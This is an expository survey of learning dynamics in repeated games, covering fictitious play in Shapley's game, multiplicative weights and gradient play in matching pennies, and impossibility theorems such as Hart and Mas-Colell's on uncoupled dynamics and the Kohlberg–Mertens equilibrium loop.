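Mathematicians started with fictitious play, in which each player plays a best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the time average of play converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, list other classes of games where it converges, including all games in which two players have two actions each, such as lopsided matching pennies. Berger later showed that it also converges in two-player games where only one player is limited to two actions. When the equilibrium is mixed, these results concern only the time average.

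Even in zero-sum games, the time average of fictitious play can converge very slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after *t* rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game in which each player has *n* actions and Row wins 1 when both choose the same action. If the players break ties in an unhelpful way, the error can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$. With ten actions, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many rounds. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, it was still unknown in 2018 whether natural ways of breaking ties make fictitious play fast.

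### Shapley's game

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a general-sum game in which fictitious play does not converge. Researchers had hoped that it would converge in general-sum games too. The table gives the version in *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024), which is a mirror image of Shapley's. Row wants to match Column's action, while Column wants to play the action after Row's, with 1 following 3.

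| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players use each action a third of the time, and each earns 1/3 a round on average.

Suppose both players start with action 1 and switch only when another action would have done strictly better against the other's past play. After the first round, Column has seen Row play 1 and moves to 2. Row has seen Column play 1 once, so Row waits two rounds, until Column's 2s outnumber that 1, and then moves to 2. Column has now seen three 1s, so Column waits four rounds, until Row's 2s outnumber them, and then moves to 3. Row follows, Column moves back to 1, and Row follows again. Both players are now playing 1 again, after six runs of 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 19 rounds.

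The second lap has runs of 29, 44, 66, 98, 145 and 214 rounds. The runs grow because the action that a player will switch to next starts with a deficit, which two earlier runs have built up. From the fifth run on, each run is as long as the one before it plus the one three before it, plus three rounds because every switch requires a strict lead. In the long run each run is therefore about 1.466 times as long as the last (the solution of $g^3 = g^2 + 1$), and each lap takes almost ten times as long as the previous lap. Row's overall frequencies, taken each time Row is about to switch, look like this:

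| Rounds so far | Row's share of action 1 | Row's share of action 2 | Row's share of action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 64% | 9% | 26% |
| 282 | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| 641 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| 1,419 | 60% | 12% | 27% |
| 3,097 | 28% | 60% | 13% |
| 6,708 | 13% | 28% | 60% |

In Shapley's game, even the time average fails to settle, because the latest run always makes up about a third of all rounds so far and keeps moving the average. In lopsided matching pennies the runs also got longer, but slowly enough that any single run became a negligible part of the history.

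The players still earn almost as much as their best fixed actions would have earned. After 6,708 rounds, Row has 2,716 and would have had 2,725 with its best fixed action. Column has 3,992 and would have had 4,001. Each player's average regret is little more than 0.001, so their joint play is very close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both also earn more than the 1/3 a round they would each get in the Nash equilibrium, because their cycle skips the three outcomes in which both get nothing. Row averages about 0.40 a round and Column about 0.60.

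*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that a few special starting points do lead to the equilibrium. Shapley stated the game as a set of inequalities between payoffs, so his proof covers a class of games, not just one table of numbers. In 1993 James Jordan found an example with three players and two actions each. The first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Fictitious play again falls into a cycle of six outcomes instead of converging to the only equilibrium.

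### Why the length of the cycle matters

Matching pennies has a cycle of four outcomes, while Shapley's and Jordan's games have cycles of six. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) explains that when fictitious play follows a stable cycle of four outcomes, its time average converges to a Nash equilibrium. By contrast, Krishna and Sjöström proved that in two-player games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the time average of continuous-time fictitious play does not converge if play repeats a cycle of more than four outcomes. Consistent with both results, Berger showed that when one player has only two actions, almost every path ends at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle of four.

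Biggar and Papadimitriou ask which cycles are stable, meaning that players still end up in them after a small change in where they start. They give a polynomial-time test for whether a given cycle is stable. They also prove that a cycle is stable if any player who moved off it alone would do worse. This condition is easy to check because it depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, and it covers versions of Shapley's and Jordan's games without ties.

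The same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, a biological model of natural selection that is also the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. So the cycling in Shapley's game does not depend on fictitious play's jumps between pure actions.

Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, prove this for multiplicative weights itself, played in rounds. They use payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 in place of 0 and 1, and they measure how different the two players' mixes are. If $r_i$ and $c_i$ are the probabilities that Row and Column give to action *i*, and both learn at the same rate, the measure is

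$$\log \max_i \frac{r_i}{c_i} - \log \min_i \frac{r_i}{c_i}.$$

This measure is zero only if the mixes are identical. Otherwise it rises every round without limit. Eventually one player gives some action a probability above 99.9% while the other gives it less than 0.1%. From then on, both players switch between almost pure strategies, in runs whose length grows geometrically, as in fictitious play. The time averages therefore also move away from equilibrium. Similar results hold when players see only the other's sampled actions, or only their own payoffs.

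The one exception is when both players begin with exactly the same mix and learn at the same moderate rate. They then stay identical, and both their day-to-day play and its time average converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast. A simulation that happened to start this way would be very misleading.

### Gradient play in matching pennies

No-regret rules can't fail in this way in two-player zero-sum games, where their time averages converge to equilibrium. This result doesn't describe day-to-day play, but we can work that out by hand for gradient play, in which players shift their probabilities slightly in whichever direction raises their expected payoff.

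Take matching pennies in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Let Row play heads with probability 1/2 + *x* and Column with probability 1/2 + *y*, so that both deviations are zero in equilibrium. Row's expected payoff is 4*xy* and Column's is −4*xy*. Row's payoff rises at rate 4*y* as *x* increases, and Column's rises at rate −4*x* as *y* increases. With a step size of 0.025, which the factor of 4 turns into an effective step of 0.1, the players move simultaneously to

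$$x' = x + 0.1y, \qquad y' = y - 0.1x.$$

Squaring both and adding them gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2),$$

because the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% every round, whatever the starting point. If Row starts at 60% heads and Column at 50%, the pair circles the equilibrium once every 63 rounds and is about 37% further away after each lap. In round 329, early in the sixth lap, Column's probability of heads hits zero.

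A smaller step only delays this. With an effective step of 0.01, the squared distance grows by 0.01% a round, and the players need about 32,000 rounds and 51 laps to get as far out. The distance grows because each player responds to the other's previous strategy, so the pair of strategies moves at a right angle to the line joining it to the equilibrium. A straight step in that direction always ends farther from the equilibrium.

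In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) studied what happens next when players keep adding up these gradients and play the valid probabilities nearest the total. They proved that total regret after *T* rounds grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, even though the step size never shrinks. Average regret therefore vanishes and the time average converges to equilibrium, but play in individual rounds moves away from it. Once play is far enough away, at least one player uses a pure strategy in every later round. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends this last finding to symmetric, rock-paper-scissors-like games with more actions.

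### Orbits in continuous time

If the steps become infinitely small and frequent, the outward drift disappears. The players' deviations then change at rates 4*y* and −4*x*, and the rate of change of $x^2 + y^2$ is 8*xy* − 8*xy* = 0, so Row and Column move around a circle forever. In the lopsided game, Row's gain from heads over tails is 4*y* and Column's is −2*x*. This keeps $2x^2 + 4y^2$ constant, so the path is an ellipse.

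Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) that this is typical. Their result covers the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family in continuous time, including gradient play and multiplicative weights, and the two players can use different rules from the family. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. Such a path can't converge to any point other than the one where it started.

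The proof uses a quantity that never changes along a path. For gradient play in matching pennies, it is the squared distance from equilibrium. For multiplicative weights, one such quantity is *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*), where *p* and *q* are the two players' probabilities of heads. It equals 1/16 in equilibrium and zero when either player stops mixing, so players who start between these extremes cannot converge to either.

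If no equilibrium uses every action, players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep shifting among the rest. Their day-to-day play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. The result extends to networks in which each player plays zero-sum games against several others, again provided that some equilibrium uses every action.

Regret does not show whether play itself converges. In continuous time, average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, much faster than the usual guarantee for play in rounds, and the time average of each player's strategy converges. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and even chaotic systems can have equally good regret.

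### Multiplicative weights in rounds, and chaos

Real players and programs move in rounds. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that multiplicative weights then drifts outward, as gradient play does. The standard analysis of this rule puts an upper limit on how fast a certain measure of distance from equilibrium can grow. They proved that this distance never shrinks when the equilibrium uses every action.

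Matching pennies shows why. The players' probabilities of heads, *p* and *q*, can be plotted as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. In continuous time, the players follow a closed oval on which *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) is constant. In discrete rounds, they take straight steps along the tangent to the oval, and because the oval curves inward, every step ends outside it. Close to the equilibrium, a learning rate of 0.1 gives almost exactly the equations of the gradient example, with the same growth of 1% a round. Further out, the players approach pure strategies but never reach them.

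*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* reaches the same conclusion for any constant learning rate. Bailey and Piliouras also allow learning rates that fall over time, which are the usual way to guarantee vanishing regret. Their theorem is about day-to-day play, but the time average still converges whenever regret vanishes. They conclude that "converging to equilibrium" is a loose description of this rule.

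Besides moving outward, paths can become unpredictable. A system is chaotic, roughly, if tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially until they dominate its behavior. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer reported chaos in rock-paper-scissors between two players who followed a continuous-time learning rule close to the replicator dynamic. They varied the payoffs for a tie, and in the zero-sum versions some starting points led to regular orbits and others to chaotic ones. Their evidence was numerical and concerned day-to-day play. Van Strien and Sparrow (2011), in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, also found chaos under fictitious play in a family of games that includes Shapley's.

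Yun Kuen Cheung and Georgios Piliouras later proved a form of chaos for learning in rounds, based on the growth of volumes. The same growth occurs in the gradient example, where each round enlarges the area of any small patch of starting points by 1%, so two pairs of players who start 0.001 apart are 0.0027 apart after 200 rounds. This growth is orderly in matching pennies, where every patch only expands and rotates. In games where the patches also stretch and fold, two simulations with slightly different rounding can soon produce completely different strategies. Even so, the time averages of no-regret players in a zero-sum game converge to equilibrium, so chaos limits forecasts of the next round much more than forecasts of long-run frequencies.

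### Only strict equilibria can attract

All the results so far about recurrence and outward drift depend on the game being zero-sum or close to it. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, proved a theorem about day-to-day play in finite games with any number of players. An equilibrium is stable if players who start near it stay near it, and attracting if players who start close enough converge to it. Under any follow-the-regularised-leader rule in continuous time, only strict equilibria can be both, so no mixed equilibrium can be.

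The proof uses cumulative payoffs instead of probabilities. These rules keep a running total of the payoff each action would have earned and turn the totals into a mix. In matching pennies, two numbers fully describe the players' state: the lead of heads over tails in Row's totals, and the same lead in Column's. Each state is then a point on a plane, with Row's lead on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical. Row's lead changes at a rate that depends only on Column's mix, and so only on the point's height. Horizontal movement therefore shifts each layer of a patch of starting points by a different distance, like cards in a pushed deck, which changes the patch's shape but not its area. Vertical movement depends only on horizontal position, so it also preserves area.

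The same holds in every finite game, because what a player's actions would earn never depends on that player's own mix. Flokas and colleagues conclude that the rules preserve volume in the space of payoffs. A fully mixed equilibrium therefore cannot be both stable and attracting. If it were, a small patch of starting points around it would shrink towards a single point, and its volume would shrink to zero.

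This argument does not rule out pure equilibria, because the leads can grow forever. Under multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1, leads of 10 and 20 correspond to probabilities of 99.995% and 99.9999998%. A patch can therefore move towards infinity and keep its full volume while all the probabilities in it approach 1. For equilibria in which only some actions or some players mix, Flokas and colleagues restrict the game to the actions in use. The equilibrium is fully mixed in this smaller game, so the first argument applies. They assume throughout that every player's unused actions are strictly worse than the ones they use, which is true of the equilibria in almost all games. Others had already shown that strict equilibria are stable and attracting under these rules, so together the results show that an equilibrium is stable and attracting exactly when it is strict.

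This theorem does not concern time averages, and it allows players to stay near a mixed equilibrium without approaching it. In the gradient example, where play moves in circles, a pair that starts one percentage point from equilibrium stays one percentage point away forever, which would count as equilibrium play for most practical purposes. Some individual paths can still converge, like those of the identical players in Shapley's game.

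The theorem also does not imply that players will find a strict equilibrium if one exists, because such an equilibrium attracts only players who start close enough to it. Others may settle into a cycle or a more complicated pattern. Flokas and colleagues show that under rules such as multiplicative weights, which always give every action some probability, any stable and attracting set of strategies includes at least one combination of pure actions. The six-outcome cycles in tie-free versions of Shapley's and Jordan's games are sets of this kind.

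Rules outside the family are another exception. In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) studied an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights that gives extra weight to the latest payoffs and spirals in toward equilibrium in zero-sum games. Flokas and colleagues nevertheless write that without a pure equilibrium "societal systems do not self-stabilize". Their theorem supports this for players who follow one family of rules exactly, but it would take experiments and field data to find out whether people or firms do so.

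### When players see only actions

Most of these proofs let players respond to each other's exact probabilities, but in a real game players see only the actions chosen, such as heads or tails. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, call this assumption "telepathic" and ask what happens without it.

One impossibility result covers two-player games with two actions each whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, such as matching pennies and its lopsided version. Each player's learning rule must meet three conditions. Its total regret after *t* rounds must grow no faster than $\sqrt{t}$ against any opponent, which is the best possible rate. It must use only the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, not their order. In any given round, the probability it assigns to an action must be monotone in the opponent's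 frequency of heads. Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$ meets all three conditions. Under these conditions, the strategies the players use in each round cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one, although their time averages do converge to it.

The reason is that such a rule must react to deviations no larger than what chance alone would produce. Suppose Column tosses a fair coin in every round, as the equilibrium requires, and Row uses multiplicative weights. In 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 50 heads over the expected 5,000 is normal. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, this surplus gives Row's heads a total lead of 200 over tails. With a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, Row's log-odds are 2, and Row plays heads 88% of the time. After a million tosses, a normal surplus is 500 and the lead is 2,000, but the learning rate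 is now 0.001, so Row's log-odds are again 2. Row's play therefore never settles, and in any late round there is a roughly one in three chance that Row favours one of the actions by at least this much, even though Column has never left the equilibrium.

A rule with optimal regret can't avoid this by reacting more slowly. Suppose Column plays the equilibrium mix for a long time and then plays only heads for a number of rounds proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. During the first phase, nothing Row does affects Row's expected payoff. In the second phase, Row must shift towards heads quickly, or regret will grow too fast. A surplus of heads this large could also have come from chance, and a rule that uses only averages responds the same way in both cases. The main proof is by contradiction. It assumes that both players' strategies converge, then shows that Column's coin tosses would still be random enough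 to keep Row's strategy from converging.

Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, found that players' strategies also diverge from the set of equilibria when they use fixed learning rates and see how each of their actions would have done against the action their opponent sampled.

Muthukumar and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that give bounded extra weight to recent rounds, and to common rules that adjust their own learning rate. The first extension matters because it includes optimistic rules, which converge when players can see each other's exact mixes. Chance variation in the actions is enough to prevent that convergence. Muthukumar and colleagues suspect that the third condition, about movement in one direction, is unnecessary, but have only partial evidence.

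The requirement of optimal regret matters more, because the proof shows that a rule with a better regret guarantee must react to smaller fluctuations. A player who accepts slower-shrinking regret can ignore ordinary chance fluctuations, and the theorem does not rule out that two such players' strategies converge.

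## Proofs that no learning rule of a given kind always reaches equilibrium

Fictitious play fails in Shapley's game and multiplicative weights moves away from equilibrium in matching pennies, but other learning rules might still succeed. A stronger kind of theorem covers many rules at once. It assumes only a property they share, such as not using the other players' payoffs, and shows that no rule with that property reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Such a theorem doesn't apply to rules that violate any of its assumptions, so its importance depends on what it assumes.

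### Players who know only their own payoffs

The best-known theorem of this kind, from Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), concerns uncoupled rules that run in continuous time without randomness or memory. The speed at which a player's mix changes depends only on everyone's current mix and that player's own payoffs, and it varies smoothly with them. No such rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even if only games with a single equilibrium are considered. Hart and Mas-Colell count a rule as convergent only if small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially. The theorem also covers rules under which players don't try to raise their payoffs. If a rule could use everyone's payoffs, players could simply compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

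The proof for finite games uses Jordan's three-player game, with the actions relabelled so that each player earns 1 for differing from the next: the first from the second, the second from the third and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays A and B half the time each. If the first player drifts to playing A 52% of the time while the others stay at 50%, a good rule would presumably pull the first player back, but an uncoupled rule can't. To see why, suppose the third player's prize for playing A against the first player's B rises from 1 to 1.083. The third player is now indifferent when the first plays A 52% of the time, so the players are exactly at the equilibrium of the altered game, and a convergent rule must leave them there. The first player's payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule the first player must also stay at 52% in the original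 game.

The same argument shows that, close to equilibrium, the first player can react only to the second player's deviation, the second only to the third's and the third only to the first's. If the deviations are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, they change at rates

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = d\,x_3, \qquad \dot x_3 = e\,x_1$$

for some numbers *c*, *d* and *e* that depend on the rule. The growth rates *λ* of such a system solve *λ*³ = *cde*. Unless *cde* is zero, in which case deviations don't die out exponentially, this equation has three solutions spaced 120 degrees apart in the complex plane, and at least one of them has a positive real part. If *c*, *d* and *e* are all −1, for example, the solutions are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87*i*. The last two describe a spiral that grows by about 65% per unit of time.

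The argument needs only games whose payoffs are arbitrarily close to those of Jordan's game, so rules of this kind fail even when the games they must handle are nearly identical. The theorem also holds when the equilibrium involves no randomising. In another example from Hart and Mas-Colell, two players each pick a point in a disc, and near the centre each wants to be twice as far out as the other in the same direction. The only equilibrium has both players at the centre, and it is strict.

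Aumann and Brandenburger observed that players are in equilibrium if each knows the others' strategies, knows their own payoffs and plays a best reply. An uncoupled rule uses just this information, so the information is not enough to guarantee that players reach an equilibrium. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, and Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", which says that some coordination has to be present in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, since a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

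### Adding a forecast

Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan found in 2005 that an uncoupled rule can converge in Jordan's game if players also track how their payoffs are changing. Each player responds to the payoffs expected a time *γ* ahead if the current trend continues. If players measure the trend exactly, a growth rate *μ* of the original system becomes *μ*/(1 − *γμ*). For the spiral above, the real part of the new rate is negative once *γ* exceeds 0.5, so the players converge.

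The right value of *γ* depends on the game. If all payoffs are a tenth as large, players who shift their mixes in proportion to payoffs react a tenth as strongly, and *γ* has to exceed 5. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) proved more general results for gradient play with extra internal state. For any isolated equilibrium in which players use all their actions, some rule of this kind converges from nearby starting points, and still does after small changes to the payoffs. But for every such rule, some rescaled version of Jordan's game has an equilibrium that the rule doesn't reach.

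The 2003 theorem therefore depends on the rule being uncoupled and also having no state beyond the player's current strategy, as *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) explains. Extra state can also make a rule less plausible. Toonsi and Shamma show that, in a coordination game with two pure equilibria and one mixed one, a rule of their type can settle at the mixed equilibrium only if it is internally unstable, so that its internal state could grow without limit even while payoffs stayed constant. They consider such rules unsuitable as models of learning.

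### Random search

Randomness offers a more general way around these proofs. Players could try strategies at random and stop when they reach an equilibrium. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each can check only whether their own action is a best reply.

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that letting players randomize does not guarantee that they reach equilibrium. The paper adds a third action, "exit", to matching pennies. If both players exit, both get 1. If only one exits, that player gets 0 and the other gets 1. The only pure equilibrium is for both to exit. Suppose players see only the last round and must settle at a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. In every outcome except the one where both exit, one player earns 1 and is playing a best reply. That player must repeat their action, because they don't know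 the other player's payoffs and the current outcome might be an equilibrium. The players therefore can't both switch to exit in the same round, and if one exits alone, the other never follows, so they never reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

Remembering one more round solves the problem. Each player repeats their last action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action is a best reply to the others'. Otherwise, they pick an action at random. After an outcome repeats, all players therefore check at the same time whether their actions are best replies. If the outcome is an equilibrium, everyone keeps repeating their action for good. If it isn't, at least one player picks at random again. This rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one.

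Reaching equilibrium this way can take a very long time. With ten players who have two actions each, there are 1,024 possible outcomes. If only one of them is an equilibrium, the players have to play it by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. With twenty players, it takes about a trillion.

For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell have players search for a block of rounds in which their action frequencies match an equilibrium. In the lopsided matching pennies game, four rounds are enough, with Row playing heads in two and Column in one. Players act at random until the same four-round block occurs twice in a row. Each player then checks whether their own frequencies in the block are a best reply to the other's, and if so keeps repeating the block. A suitable repeated block appears after a few thousand rounds on average. Frequencies accurate to the nearest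 5% would require a 20-round block, which repeats by chance only about once in a trillion rounds.

Even when the search succeeds, play may not look much like equilibrium. Suppose the block is heads, heads, tails, tails for Row and heads, tails, tails, tails for Column. Both players' frequencies match the equilibrium exactly, but Column earns 1/4 a round instead of the equilibrium's 1/2, and could earn 1 by noticing the pattern and always choosing the opposite of Row. Hart and Mas-Colell fix this by adding occasional random delays, which make the joint frequencies approach those of independent mixing.

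The probabilities that players use in each round are harder to make converge. Suppose Row remembers only the last 100 rounds. If both players mix as the equilibrium requires, chance will sooner or later produce 100 consecutive rounds in which both play heads, and Row should still play heads with probability one half after that. Now change Column's payoffs so that heads always earns 1 and tails 0. In the only equilibrium of this game, both players always play heads, so after the same 100 rounds Row should play heads with certainty. Row's payoffs and memory are identical in the two cases, so any rule must get one of them wrong. Hart and Mas-Colell use this argument to prove that no rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds can guarantee convergence. A player who can store a finite amount of information indefinitely avoids the problem. Once a block passes the test, the player records its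 frequencies and uses them as probabilities in every later round. This meets Fudenberg and Kreps's standard for learning a mixed strategy, but only approximately.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young pioneered this kind of rule with their hypothesis-testing rule in the early 2000s. Each player guesses the opponent's strategy, plays close to a best reply to that guess and occasionally tests it against the opponent's past play. If the test rejects the guess, the player draws a new one at random. According to Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 paper, play under this rule is near equilibrium most of the time but moves away from it infinitely often.

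Players using Foster and Young's later rule, regret testing, don't need to see what others do or even know that they have opponents. A player keeps one mix for a long block of rounds and occasionally tries other actions. If those trials gave noticeably higher payoffs than the mix, the player picks a new mix at random. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi modified it so that the players' mixes converge with probability one to an exact equilibrium in almost all games. To do this, the rule has to change over time and use an unlimited stretch of the past.

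Young's trial-and-error rule is for games with pure equilibria. Players repeat an action they are content with, experiment occasionally and keep whatever pays more. A player whose payoff falls and stays low, even though they haven't changed their action, becomes discontent and tries actions at random for a while. In almost all games with a pure equilibrium, players spend nearly all their time at one. Babichenko (2012) showed in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* that no finite-memory rule that uses only a player's own actions and payoffs can raise the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium to 100% in almost all games that have one. He also found a rule that succeeds for approximate equilibria.

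Memory and guessing play a similar role in quantum games. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) studies games in which strategies are quantum states and no physical device can turn an unknown state into the best reply to it. It gives four such games and proves that no uncoupled rule without memory converges in all of them. With two bits of memory, a player can guess which of the four states the opponent is using, test the guess every round and replace it when the test fails.

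It is doubtful that random-search rules count as learning. Hart and Mas-Colell call theirs forms of exhaustive search, and players learn almost nothing from a failed attempt about where to look next. The rules also seem to require free experimentation. In Jordan's game, forbidding players to use whichever action is currently worst turns the search into best-reply play, which never converges. No uncoupled rule can avoid the delay in large groups, because the communication bounds of Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein apply to every such rule and grow exponentially with the number of players. Uncoupled players can find an equilibrium by random search, but this is little reason to expect that people or firms will find one.

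### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. Their players may know everyone's payoffs and have unlimited computing power, and the theorem still finds a game that defeats them. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had introduced this game in 1986 for another purpose:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
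|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

It has six pure equilibria: top-left, top-right, middle-right, middle-centre, bottom-centre and bottom-left. Each differs from the next in only one player's action, and that player is indifferent between the two actions. Every mixture of those two actions is therefore also an equilibrium. The last equilibrium connects to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six edges.

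Milionis and colleagues consider deterministic, continuous rules that take the players' current mixes to their next ones, and they set two conditions. First, players at an equilibrium must stay there. Second, some measure of the distance still to go must fall whenever players are not at an equilibrium, and it must be the same throughout any connected set of equilibria. In this game, the second condition means that players who start near the loop stay near it and players who start elsewhere approach it.

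No rule can do this, and a rubber sheet stretched across a wire hoop illustrates why. Each point of the sheet moves according to the rule. Points on the hoop stay where they are and all others move towards it, so eventually the whole sheet must lie inside a thin tube around the wire. But the sheet is still attached all the way round the hoop, so it can't fit into the tube without tearing, and a continuous rule can't tear it. The real space of strategies has four dimensions, two for each player, but it also has no holes that would prevent the sheet from spanning the loop.

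The theorem does not rule out players reaching equilibrium from every starting point. On a disc, for example, a rule could move every point straight up, slowing to a halt at the rim. Every path then ends on the rim, including one that starts just inside the bottom and crosses the whole disc. This rule converges in the ordinary sense but does not meet the theorem's definition, because a tiny push away from an equilibrium at the bottom sends the players to a distant one at the top. Biggar and colleagues stress this point. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, a rule that moves players straight toward one chosen equilibrium converges from every starting point.

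The game is also degenerate, which means that its loop depends on exact ties between payoffs, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. Milionis and colleagues address this with a version of the result for approximate equilibria. If the tolerance is small enough, the approximate equilibria form a thick ring around the loop, and small changes to the payoffs leave the ring intact. The impossibility then holds for a whole range of games. This version needs a stronger assumption, that players stop moving as soon as they reach any approximate equilibrium, so it does not cover a rule under which they keep improving inside the ring.

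These proofs also don't apply to random rules. If two players choose new mixed strategies at random every round, they will eventually land arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although this takes exponentially long.

Soleymani and colleagues (2026) found a loop in a smooth zero-sum game, where it doesn't depend on tied entries in a payoff table. Each player picks a point in a cube, *x* for one and *y* for the other, and the first player receives

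$$x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_2 + \tfrac12\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

while the second loses the same amount. The second player does best to copy the first. The first-order equilibria are then the points where both players sit together on a closed path along six of the cube's twelve edges, plus one point at the centre. On the edge from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), for example, moving along the edge makes no first-order difference to the first player, who would gain only by leaving the cube.

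They prove that no continuous, deterministic method can keep all these points fixed while drawing every starting point towards the set at a uniform rate. The theorem covers gradient methods with changing step sizes, and also optimistic and momentum methods if their memory adds no new topological features. It does not cover random or discontinuous methods, methods that converge to one selected equilibrium, or methods that keep moving along the loop. As with the Kohlberg–Mertens game, a version for approximate equilibria still holds when the payoffs change slightly.

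But this standard is more demanding than the one in the 2023 theorem. A cube is in one piece, so no continuous rule can map the whole cube onto two separate places while leaving both fixed. Any game with two separate equilibria therefore fails the standard, and here the centre point's separation from the loop is enough to cause the failure. A method that had the centre as an unstable resting point and led almost every other start to the loop would also fail, though many people would call it successful.

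### Convergent rules that nobody knows how to compute

Almost all games are non-degenerate and have a finite, odd number of equilibria. Convergent rules exist for these games, and the simplest is again to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. Biggar and colleagues describe another family of rules that uses all the equilibria. They order the equilibria along some direction and cut the space of strategies through every second one. On each cut, players move towards the equilibrium that lies on it. In each region between cuts, they move towards the equilibrium inside that region. Near the cuts, the rule blends these movements so that the direction of movement changes continuously.

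These rules only help a player who already knows the equilibria. Biggar and colleagues use the information in a single step to prove that this drawback is unavoidable for both families. If a rule heads straight for an equilibrium, its step determines a line that contains the equilibrium. Searching that line is easy, because each point on it corresponds to one number, and each equilibrium condition in a two-player game becomes a quadratic inequality in that number. Anyone who could compute the step quickly in every game could therefore find equilibria quickly, and P would equal PPAD.

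In the family with cuts, a step from a random point heads straight towards an equilibrium if the game has only one, but almost never does if the game has several. Taking one step and searching along its line for an equilibrium would therefore show whether a game has more than one. Deciding this is NP-hard, so a fast version of the rule would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

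Their Impossibility Conjecture extends this to all rules, however many steps they need. Under the conjecture, if some rule converges in every game and each of its steps takes polynomial time to compute, then P = PPAD.

Biggar and colleagues prove a weaker statement about rules that come with a measure of progress. If both the rule's steps and the measure were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would become a local search, which repeatedly moves to a better point until there is none. Every problem in PPAD would then belong to PLS, the class of such searches, but complexity theorists think this is false. So if a convergent rule with easily computed steps exists, it probably has no easily computed measure of how close the players are to equilibrium.

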